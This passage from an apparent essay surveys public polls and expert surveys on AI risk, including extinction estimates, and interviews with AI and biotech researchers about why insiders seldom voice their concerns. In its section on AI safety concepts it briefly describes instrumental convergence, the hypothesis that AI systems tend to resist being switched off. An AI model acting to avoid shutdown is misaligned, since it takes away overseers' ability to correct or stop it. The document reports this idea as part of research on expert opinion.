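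The experts' approach is not obviously better for judging a danger that has never killed anyone. Counting yearly deaths leaves out such a danger unless someone has calculated its probability, and nobody had a reliable calculation for the machines that worried Joy. Lay people who ask how bad the worst disaster could be are asking something important, though their dread does not show how likely that disaster is.

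### Unease about AI

Pew Research Center, a non-profit polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew recruits its panel at random from home addresses, and the latest round covered 3,488 adults in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives these shares for "more concerned than excited":

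| Year | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the national rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became popular. The total has barely changed since, but only because concern kept rising among adults under 30 while falling by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

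Pew's question does not specify what people are concerned about, but jobs are clearly part of it. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In a 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup found that 79% expected job losses, up from 73%.

In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts but 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Pew surveyed 5,410 U.S. adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. It found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so they included people who study business, policy and ethics as well as people who build models. Pew could not weight the experts' answers because there are no reliable figures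 on who works in the field, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

The two groups disagreed sharply about jobs, with 56% of the public but 25% of experts highly concerned about losses. Similar shares of the public (66%) and experts (70%) were highly concerned about inaccurate information. Most of the public (59%) and most experts (55%) also had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts, that distrust was more common at universities (60%) than in private companies (39%). Working for a company may make people trust the industry, or people who already trust it may be more likely to take jobs there.

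Pew's question about the next 20 years does not measure whether experts see a small chance that AI will kill everyone. An expert may see that chance and still expect AI to do good overall, as many AI researchers do when asked directly in surveys.

### Jobs, dependence and corporate power

The most detailed list of public fears comes from Anthropic, which sells the Claude AI models. It commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) showed respondents 20 possible harms and asked them to mark each one that concerned them personally, then to rate their worry on a five-point scale. It counted everyone above the lowest point as worried.

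The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that job loss was the most common fear about AI among Americans, at 64%. It was followed by "cognitive dependency", or losing the ability to think for oneself, at 56%, and misinformation at 52%. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last at 27%. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

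Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject and presented the results alongside its own policy proposals, but YouGov did the fieldwork and the 15% figure is hardly flattering to the company. A bigger problem is that "worried" includes people who were only somewhat worried, so the percentages are a poor measure of how worried people were.

Fear of dependence also seems to be mostly about the future, or about other people. Only about a fifth of those who worried about it said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who did not worry.

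Other polls also found that more people worry about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults the same month, most people worried that AI would harm people on its own, but more worried that people would misuse it.

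The public's most common worries are closer to the Luddites' grievances than to Joy's. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI fear that it will work as advertised, while insiders who warn of losing control of AI fear that it will not do what its makers want. These fears differ in kind, so public distrust is not a milder version of the insiders' fear of catastrophe. An engineer can think the public is wrong about jobs and still be terrified of losing control of AI, or share all of the public's complaints about corporate power and see no risk of extinction.

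Public hostility to AI seems to have more than one source. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about 60% of people, regardless of party, supported limits on new data centres, with water supplies and electricity prices among their concerns. TPM's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* calls this opposition and the fear of extinction "two distinct channels". This is a commentator's interpretation, and testing it would require knowing whether the same people hold both views. Distrust of the companies could also make people more willing to believe a warning about their products.

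### Polls on extinction

Many people say that AI could end humanity, but the number depends heavily on the question. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and its pollster Lakshya Jain presented the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, according to The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

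| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Worry about a rogue AI destroying civilisation | 27% worried |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certainly" |
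| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The results differed because the questions did, not because opinion fell by half between the first poll and the third and then more than doubled by September. People who say they are "concerned" about extinction may mean that it seems probable, or only that it would be terrible. Quinnipiac asked whether AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival, which is easy to agree with. A "moderate" risk could mean 5% to one person and 50% to another.

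Support for a remedy also depends on the options that a survey offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe. Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose to pause. When Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, 47% preferred that, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. A campaign group can therefore get a higher figure through its choice of options, without falsifying anything.

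People outside the United States share this fear. Public First asked the same questions of more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain, Germany and France. The Ukrainian-language site Irtafax reports that between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17% in the United States.

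YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 American citizens in February and March about technology in general. It found that 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race. The share was nearly the same, 43%, among those who had ever worked in the technology industry. But that group included only about 350 people, who could have held any job at a technology company, so most of them would not count as insiders in AI.

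### The resignations of autumn 2026

Pollsters found considerable alarm about AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a poll conducted on 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings.

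It is harder to show that the resignations caused the alarm. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race had already risen between March and August 2025. Eleven months before Coxon left, Yahoo News found that a majority expected AI to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac has repeated one question often enough to show a trend, which has no turning point in September. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By late September it was 53%. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because people newly afraid of extinction might still give the same answer about daily life.

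Political loyalty may matter more than any single warning. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same events, but their leaders responded differently. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence that month, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race.

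The resignations probably drew attention to a fear that was already common. It is unclear how many people they persuaded, because YouGov's comparison goes back three years and Quinnipiac's question is not about extinction. Coxon also left during an election campaign and around the time that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown.

### How deeply people believe it

Even among voters in The Argument's poll who thought AI would probably end humanity, more than nine in ten ranked at least two other issues higher. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Yahoo News found that 85% of people who had used chatbots considered them at least somewhat helpful. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported in October 2026 that half of Britons still used AI every week.

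Jain concludes in the headline that these voters "don't care", which goes too far. The question sets no date, so some may think extinction is centuries away, and others may believe that voting cannot prevent it. Rent and medical bills are also more pressing this month. But some respondents probably do not believe what they told the pollster. Online polls always include a few people who click at random or as a joke, and their responses most distort the results for extreme answers, such as the one that AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity.

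Using a chatbot is poor evidence that someone doubts the danger, because one person's quitting would not make anyone safer. An engineer who fears the technology but keeps building it can make the same excuse, although the engineer's contribution is larger. Better evidence of conviction would be a sacrifice, such as giving up a salary. Telling a pollster that humanity is doomed requires no sacrifice, so the fair comparison for these polls is with anonymous surveys of experts.

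## Surveys of experts

If people inside a field see less danger in it than others do, that alone could explain why few of them warn. Researchers have tested this by surveying toxicologists about chemicals, scientists and engineers about nuclear waste, and, since 2016, AI researchers about human extinction.

### Employers and disciplines

*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared 170 members of the Society of Toxicology, an American professional body, with 262 lay people. The toxicologists considered dose, since almost anything is harmless in a small enough amount, and saw much less danger in chemicals than the public did. But toxicologists in industry saw less danger than those in universities and government, although all had similar training.

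Toxicologists in these surveys disagreed sharply about whether animal tests can predict harm to people, which left plenty of room for personal judgement. Slovic later wrote that industry toxicologists trusted animal tests slightly more than other toxicologists did, but that many of them doubted a test when it suggested that a chemical caused cancer. Their employers' interests could explain the change, as could a scientific argument of the period that huge doses give animals tumours that small doses would never cause.

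Scientists may also choose employers who share their outlook. Frances Lynn surveyed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists in the 1980s. Those in industry were more politically conservative than those in government and universities, and they preferred scientific assumptions that made a substance look safer. Lynn surveyed each person only once, so she could not tell whether conservative students had taken industry jobs or years in industry had changed people's politics.

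Barke and Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear power and nuclear waste for *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993). Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not agreed to them. Whatever their discipline, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more danger than business consultants and scientists in federal organisations or private laboratories.

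Physicists and engineers design reactors, while life scientists study what radiation does to bodies. This fits the suspicion, prompted by Joy and Rich Gold, who both worked in computing and were frightened of biology, that danger is easier to see in someone else's field. It does not show who was right, since engineers may worry less than biologists about nuclear waste because they know more about how well containers hold it.

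### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, found that closeness to a technology can also produce doubt. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance, he interviewed people who designed, managed and criticised the missiles. Engineers who estimated the missiles' accuracy were moderately uncertain. They knew their estimates relied on assumptions, such as that a missile fired over the North Pole would behave like one on a test range. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the estimates had few doubts. Outsiders, such as supporters of the rival bomber force, doubted the most.

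People at a middle distance from the production of knowledge are less uncertain about it than those who produce it or those furthest away, a pattern MacKenzie called the certainty trough. If the pattern is general, hands-on researchers should be readier to see a danger than the managers, salespeople and officials who rely on their results, and a survey that groups them all as insiders would miss the difference.

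MacKenzie sketched the curve from his interviews without measuring it. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, argued in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that people who build a model can become too attached to it to see its faults. The physicists who reviewed Brookhaven's collider and later withdrew their most reassuring phrases fit her account better than MacKenzie's.

### What AI researchers answered in 2023

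In October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked random groups of participants different questions about extinction to see how much the wording mattered.

| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
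|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control future AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

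The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. The median is 5%. The mean is 16.2%, and two-thirds of it comes from the person who said 55%. The real answers to the question in the top row had almost exactly this spread. So a headline that "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" and one that gives 16% can both be accurate, though neither shows how much the researchers disagreed.

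The wording of the question affected the answers. The group asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a median probability twice as high as the group asked about extinction from AI in general. This is inconsistent, because the general question includes loss of control. A specific cause may be easier to imagine. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" also covers futures in which everybody survives but machines make the decisions, so none of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone.

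Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave answers nearly a million times lower than those who did not. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, but few have any practice forecasting existential risks.

### Who replies

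Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. That is normal for a large survey of experts, but the participants' views may differ from those of the other researchers. Of those who took part, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 10% or more. The share among everyone contacted would be about 6% if none of the other researchers held that view, and about 91% if all of them did.

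Grace and colleagues described their survey only vaguely in the invitation, so that people would not join because they cared about extinction, and offered each participant $50. They also looked for signs that the replies were unrepresentative and found nothing that would change the results much. A greater limitation for studying insiders is that they invited only people who had recently published, which left out engineers at AI companies who do not publish.

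A survey at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much self-selection can affect the figures. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked almost the same question of people attending a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from about 50% to 70%. The question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably also raised their answers. Only ten of the 89 called themselves experts, and none of those ten raised their estimate.

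### How many see a danger

Some 58% of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at 5% or more, 38% put it at 10% or more, and about one in ten put it at 25% or more. The share who saw a threat therefore depends on the threshold, but it was more than a tiny minority at all three.

Most of these worried researchers were not pessimists. About two-thirds of all participants thought that good outcomes were likelier than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. While 70% of participants wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future and 38% preferred faster progress. In a separate question, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The same researcher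 may think that the public's fears are confused and that AI will probably do great good, yet see a 5% chance of disaster. She might well feel that a public warning would misrepresent her views.

AI researchers were privately worried long before many of them said so in public. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a 2016 survey in which the median researcher already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. The median was still 5% in 2022 and 2023. From 2022 to 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Yet public warnings from AI researchers multiplied in 2023. A rise in the number of insiders who saw a danger therefore does not explain the increase in warnings well. A few prominent people may have changed their minds, which would barely affect a survey of thousands,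 or worried people may have become more willing to speak publicly.

The answers from 2023 are now out of date, because AI has kept advancing quickly. Kestin and Soares note that by 2025 AI could win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. Researchers who gave a low estimate because the danger seemed distant may have raised it since.

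A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts about nearer and smaller disasters. It ran in three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds the experts read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was above 10% if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

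These percentages cannot be used to update the estimates of extinction. Saeri and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Their panel also included people who work on AI policy and governance, who are not insiders in the sense of building AI. The survey does show that many people who study AI risks professionally expect serious trouble soon.

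### What researchers know about the arguments

Insiders might see little danger because they have never studied the arguments that it exists. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people in AI, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and got 111 responses. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, and 42% that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

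Field also asked participants how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it, whereas no participant was that unfamiliar with machine learning algorithms. More participants (47%) knew the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI to pursue human interests reliably, well or fairly well.

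Participants who knew more about safety ideas worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The evidence for this is thin, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject. The links were also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

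If ignorance were the main cause, reading the arguments should change minds. Field randomly gave participants one of four short texts, including an extract from Joy's 2000 essay and a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. No text changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. This is also weak evidence, because only 87 people, or about 22 per text, answered the questions after the reading, and each had read only one short text.

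Like industry toxicologists, the AI professionals in industry were a little calmer than the academics. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, they averaged 3.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Judging by the averages, only about 14 people from industry and seven safety researchers answered, and most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship as Field. With such small groups, the 0.3 gap between industry and academics could easily be chance.

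### Disagreement about the future

Experts who dismiss the danger of AI mostly seem to share the values of those who fear it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them AI researchers. They compared 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and what would cause what, and rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks the danger is manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

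Insiders expect AI to be able to do more than the public does. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff, while the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults similar questions. Anthropic published the comparison in October as *The AI Expectations Gap*. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while American workers expected 28%.

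Anthropic staff and the American public largely agreed about what AI could do in 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expected this by the end of 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of Americans thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

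Access to better models could explain the gap, although TecnoAndroid infers that it cannot, because it should also have affected judgements of the present. Someone who has watched several unreleased models improve would use that trend to predict the ability of the next one. Experience with AI also mattered among the public. Of Americans who regularly used AI at work, 56% expected it to master at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. But the staff also have a stake in high expectations, because their employer's value depends on them, and people who expected little from AI would have been less likely to apply.

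These answers are about ability, and a person who expects AI to make great discoveries may be delighted, but they are also relevant to the fear of losing control. An outsider who believes that AI will never do a scientist's job has little reason to worry that it will escape human control, whereas an insider who expects it to do that job within a year or two has to consider the possibility. In toxicology and nuclear waste, by contrast, the experts closest to the industry played down dangers that alarmed the public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes an "AI twilight zone", in which most people find AI only modestly useful while many of its builders fear that it could destroy humanity. The surveys only partly support this contrast, because the public also tells pollsters that it fears extinction.

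Anthropic's staff were also more pessimistic than the public about jobs. Most expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected no more than about 8%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查：大多数员工相信到 2030 年 AI 能完成至少八成工作*. But in 2024 Pew found that AI experts in general worried less about job losses than the public did. The difference may come from the two years between the surveys or from the kind of people who join Anthropic.

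### Who enters a field and who leaves

People who think a technology is dangerous may avoid working on it or leave, as Rotblat left Los Alamos. Kestin and Soares mention this as a reason surveys of AI researchers could understate the danger. Some AI companies have the opposite effect, because they attract worried people who want to make the technology safer. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI and made safety part of their new company's purpose.

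An invented example shows how much career choices could distort a survey. Suppose 1,000 students could enter a field and 300 of them think it dangerous. If 60% of the worried students and 10% of the others choose something else, 120 of the 750 people who enter the field are worried, or 16%, down from 30% of the original group. Now suppose one company advertises its concern for safety and hires its staff of 100 from the field, half of them worried. Of the 650 people who work elsewhere, 70 are worried, or 11%. Surveyors would find a large difference between employers even though nobody had changed their mind.

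These surveys do not show whether working in their jobs made industry toxicologists calm and gave people at Anthropic high expectations, or whether they chose those jobs because they already held such beliefs. To find out, a researcher would have to question the same people before they took the job and again some years later, which none of these surveys did.

Some of the people most worried about AI run AI companies, so worry clearly does not keep everyone out of the field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who campaign for a halt, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10–25%. It also reports that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated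 that he takes part because others would build it without him. This race argument allows people who see the danger to join the field with a clear conscience.

### From private estimates to public warnings

These surveys address only the first of the three steps, the share of insiders who see a danger. But a survey can be compared with a count of people who spoke up, and a rough comparison is possible for AI in 2023.

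In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. That autumn, about 1,000 of the researchers who replied to a survey by Grace and colleagues put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. If the researchers who did not reply held similar views, about 7,000 of those contacted would have put it that high. Even if every signatory were among these 7,000, fewer than one in seven of them would have signed the statement, and many signatories were not among them.

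The estimate is crude, because some worried researchers never saw the statement and others may have disliked its wording. It still suggests that most AI researchers who privately saw a serious chance of disaster did not sign a public warning, even though signing one sentence alongside the heads of the leading companies is among the easiest ways to warn.

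## Interviews with researchers about risk in their own fields

Surveys can show that many insiders keep their worries to themselves, but rarely why. To look for reasons, Hyams and Nathan, who study politics at the University of Warwick, interviewed researchers in AI and in biotechnology involving dangerous germs.

The interviewers held fifteen interviews, each lasting between 30 and 80 minutes. They began with their own and their colleagues' contacts, asked those people to suggest others, and then sought interviewees who would fill gaps in seniority, specialty, country, gender and policy experience. More than a third of the interviewees were at the top of their field, and half of the rest were very senior. Four-fifths of all the interviewees worked in the United States and the others in the European Union.

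Hyams and Nathan analysed the transcripts by labelling each passage that expressed a recurring idea, then rereading everything and regrouping the labels. For example, some interviewees described scientists as engineers and others spoke of an imperative to create, and both ideas went under a broader label, the neutrality of the scientist. The most important labels became four themes: the engineering mindset, self-government, pure incentives, and norms and persuasion. One researcher led the analysis and the other challenged it, but different readers might still have sorted the passages differently.

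### The engineering mindset

Hyams and Nathan use "engineering mindset" to mean an overriding interest in how something works and in getting it to work. One AI researcher was happier "just focusing on understanding and building stuff" than thinking about policy. A senior AI researcher wished he never had to think about policy, which he found "boring and distressing."

Boredom and distress would keep a researcher quiet for different reasons. A bored researcher may never look into a danger, and so never learn of it. A distressed one may have seen enough to be upset and decided to stop thinking about it. He might admit his worry in an anonymous survey, but he would be unlikely to sign a public statement.

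Hyams and Nathan do not treat the mindset as a moral defect, but as a result of scientists following their curiosity where it is rewarded. Scientists can see their research advance, while politics seems to them irrational or hard to make progress in. One interviewee took a darker view, saying that the "joy and pleasure of discovery" is strong enough for scientists to find a reason to continue whatever the danger. Rotblat had said much the same about his colleagues at Los Alamos.

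### Rules, money and persuasion

Interviewees in both biology and AI said that nobody outside their field was governing them. "We can't get anyone else to govern us," a leading biologist complained. An AI expert said that leaving control to the people who understand the work would put "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop." Several interviewees admired a voluntary consortium of companies that make DNA to order, although it covers only about 80% of orders. One of its founders recalled having to "stare down" people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who released it.

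Only one interviewee, a scientist at the European Commission, suggested unprompted that everyone a technology might affect should have a say. The view that experts should settle such questions among themselves discourages public warnings, because researchers who hold it have little reason to go to a newspaper.

Interviewees doubted that scientists would reach another agreement like the one at Asilomar in 1975. One said that biologists had "walked away with the notion that there was nothing to worry about," because recombinant DNA turned out to be safe. This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, biologists have judged a precaution by how things turned out, which is outcome bias. Anyone who proposes another pause would then face colleagues who remember the last one as a false alarm.

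Interviewees explained how their fields behave mostly in terms of money. Several said that technical work pays best, and one described technical experts leaving Washington for salaries in California. Hyams and Nathan point out that this explanation places responsibility on outside forces and lets the scientific community avoid examining itself.

One interviewee said insiders may stay silent because warning that a technology is both horribly destructive and easy to obtain makes other people "want to explore it," and the attention helps them work out how to build it. Researchers call such knowledge an information hazard. On this view, the most frightened insiders could be the least likely to speak up. The argument is strongest for a weapon that a small group could make now, and much weaker for something like mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet.

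Interviewees were less comfortable with moral argument. A senior biologist who had achieved reforms by finding arrangements that suited everyone said, "I'm not trying to convince anybody." Other interviewees thought a prominent disaster would change attitudes quickly. A few said that effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, kept people working on catastrophic risk when their profession gave them no reason to.

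### Exceptions among the indifferent

Many interviewees held detailed opinions on policy, from screening DNA orders to the legal status of advanced AI, but described their colleagues as uninterested or hostile. One said that scientists had "a lot of growing up" to do. A microbiologist who now works on policy had tried to warn researchers working on horsepox, a relative of smallpox, that their project would be controversial, and thought they did not realize how controversial it would be. Hyams and Nathan call this pattern exceptionalism, because people who took a view on ethics or policy presented this as setting them apart.

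They offer two explanations. Scientists may care more about these matters than they admit to one another, so that each wrongly believes the others are indifferent. Or the interviewees may have been right about their colleagues but unlike them, because the people who agreed to an interview were the ones with opinions to share.

The second explanation depends on concerned researchers being more willing than their colleagues to be interviewed. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers care about the dangers of their work. If all 200 would accept an interview but only one in ten of the others would, about seven in ten interviewees would be concerned, and each could truthfully say that most colleagues were not. Hyams and Nathan do not report how many people turned them down, and they caution against generalising from either explanation.

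For AI, surveys give the first explanation some support. A senior AI researcher told Hyams and Nathan that only a "small minority" in the field took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously. But as early as 2016, the median AI researcher in a survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. The two statements do not quite conflict, because a person can give that answer without accepting any particular argument about misalignment, but the survey suggests more unease than the interviewee noticed. If such misjudgements are common, publishing anonymous surveys within a field might encourage worried researchers to speak by showing them that others are worried too.

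Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these attitudes are. Even if Hyams and Nathan had chosen the fifteen at random and five had shared an opinion, the share of the profession holding it could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The group is also too small to compare AI with biology or companies with universities, and it included nobody working in China. The interviews also don't show what people do, and someone who claims to be unusually concerned may never have objected to an experiment.

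The interviews are also old by the standards of AI. Hyams and Nathan submitted their article in January 2021, before ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023. Later interviews have covered more people or people closer to the most advanced systems. Field cites Vael Gates's interviews with around 100 AI experts about AI risk. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews from August and September 2025 with at least eleven research scientists who worked, or had worked, at companies that train the most capable AI models. The interviewers promised anonymity by default and let participants review their quotations before publication. These protections make it easier to be candid, though the review also lets a nervous participant soften a remark.

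### Criticism of the field next door

Interviewees discussing threats to humanity often pointed to a field adjacent to their own. A researcher who had watched rules develop for companies that make DNA to order was "amazed" that the designers of new proteins had none. Another doubted that people developing new weapons could recognise dangerous information and keep it from spreading.

Hyams and Nathan link this habit to David Collingridge's 1980 argument that by the time people understand a technology's effects, it may be too entrenched to change. Early researchers therefore have more influence than they realise. But in these interviews, they tended to be absorbed in the science, while the people who worried about the consequences worked in nearby fields and had little power over the technology. Most of the warnings in the dispute over altered influenza also came from neighbouring specialties.

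Researchers also risk less by criticising a neighbouring field than their own. An expert on DNA synthesis won't lose a grant by demanding rules for protein design, and the people she offends won't be at her next laboratory meeting. She may know less about the precautions that protein designers already take, in which case some of her alarm comes from ignorance.

The pattern is less clear than Hyams and Nathan suggest. One of their examples, a computer scientist, said that colleagues knew someone would have to build institutions "to control this thing that we're building" but thought it was "somebody else's job." The word "we" makes this a criticism of the speaker's own field. Interviewees who complained that their colleagues resisted being governed were also criticising their own profession, though they were careful to exclude themselves.

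### Unwritten limits

Fear of controversy can make scientists avoid a subject. Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005) reported in *Science* on interviews with 41 academics at leading American universities, mostly in sociology, microbiology, neuroscience, psychology and research on drugs and alcohol. Nearly half felt constrained by formal rules, but the group as a whole felt more affected by informal limits, which many discovered only when someone attacked their work. One microbiologist avoided experiments on large mammals such as primates because of animal rights activists, wanting to "lunatic-proof my life as much as possible."

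*Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011), a longer report on the same interviews, describes how researchers learn these limits from stories about colleagues. A drug and alcohol researcher told of someone who lost state funding for a study of controlled drinking by alcoholics and left the field. Such stories influence researchers who have never been in trouble themselves. Of the interviewees, 39% said that they or their colleagues had dropped or withheld research because it went against their discipline's accepted ideas.

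The interviewees enjoyed controversy among scientists, which generates new studies and grants. They hated controversy with officials or the public because it took up their time, threatened their funding and could spread to everyone using the same methods. A public warning of catastrophe is likely to cause this second kind of controversy, which would harm the warner's colleagues as well as the warner.

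Many interviewees also separated knowledge from its uses. One microbiologist said, "What you do with it is something else." About two-thirds agreed that scientists should seek and report the truth regardless of its ethical or social implications, and more than half agreed that society may limit what they study. At least ten of the 41 must have agreed with both statements.

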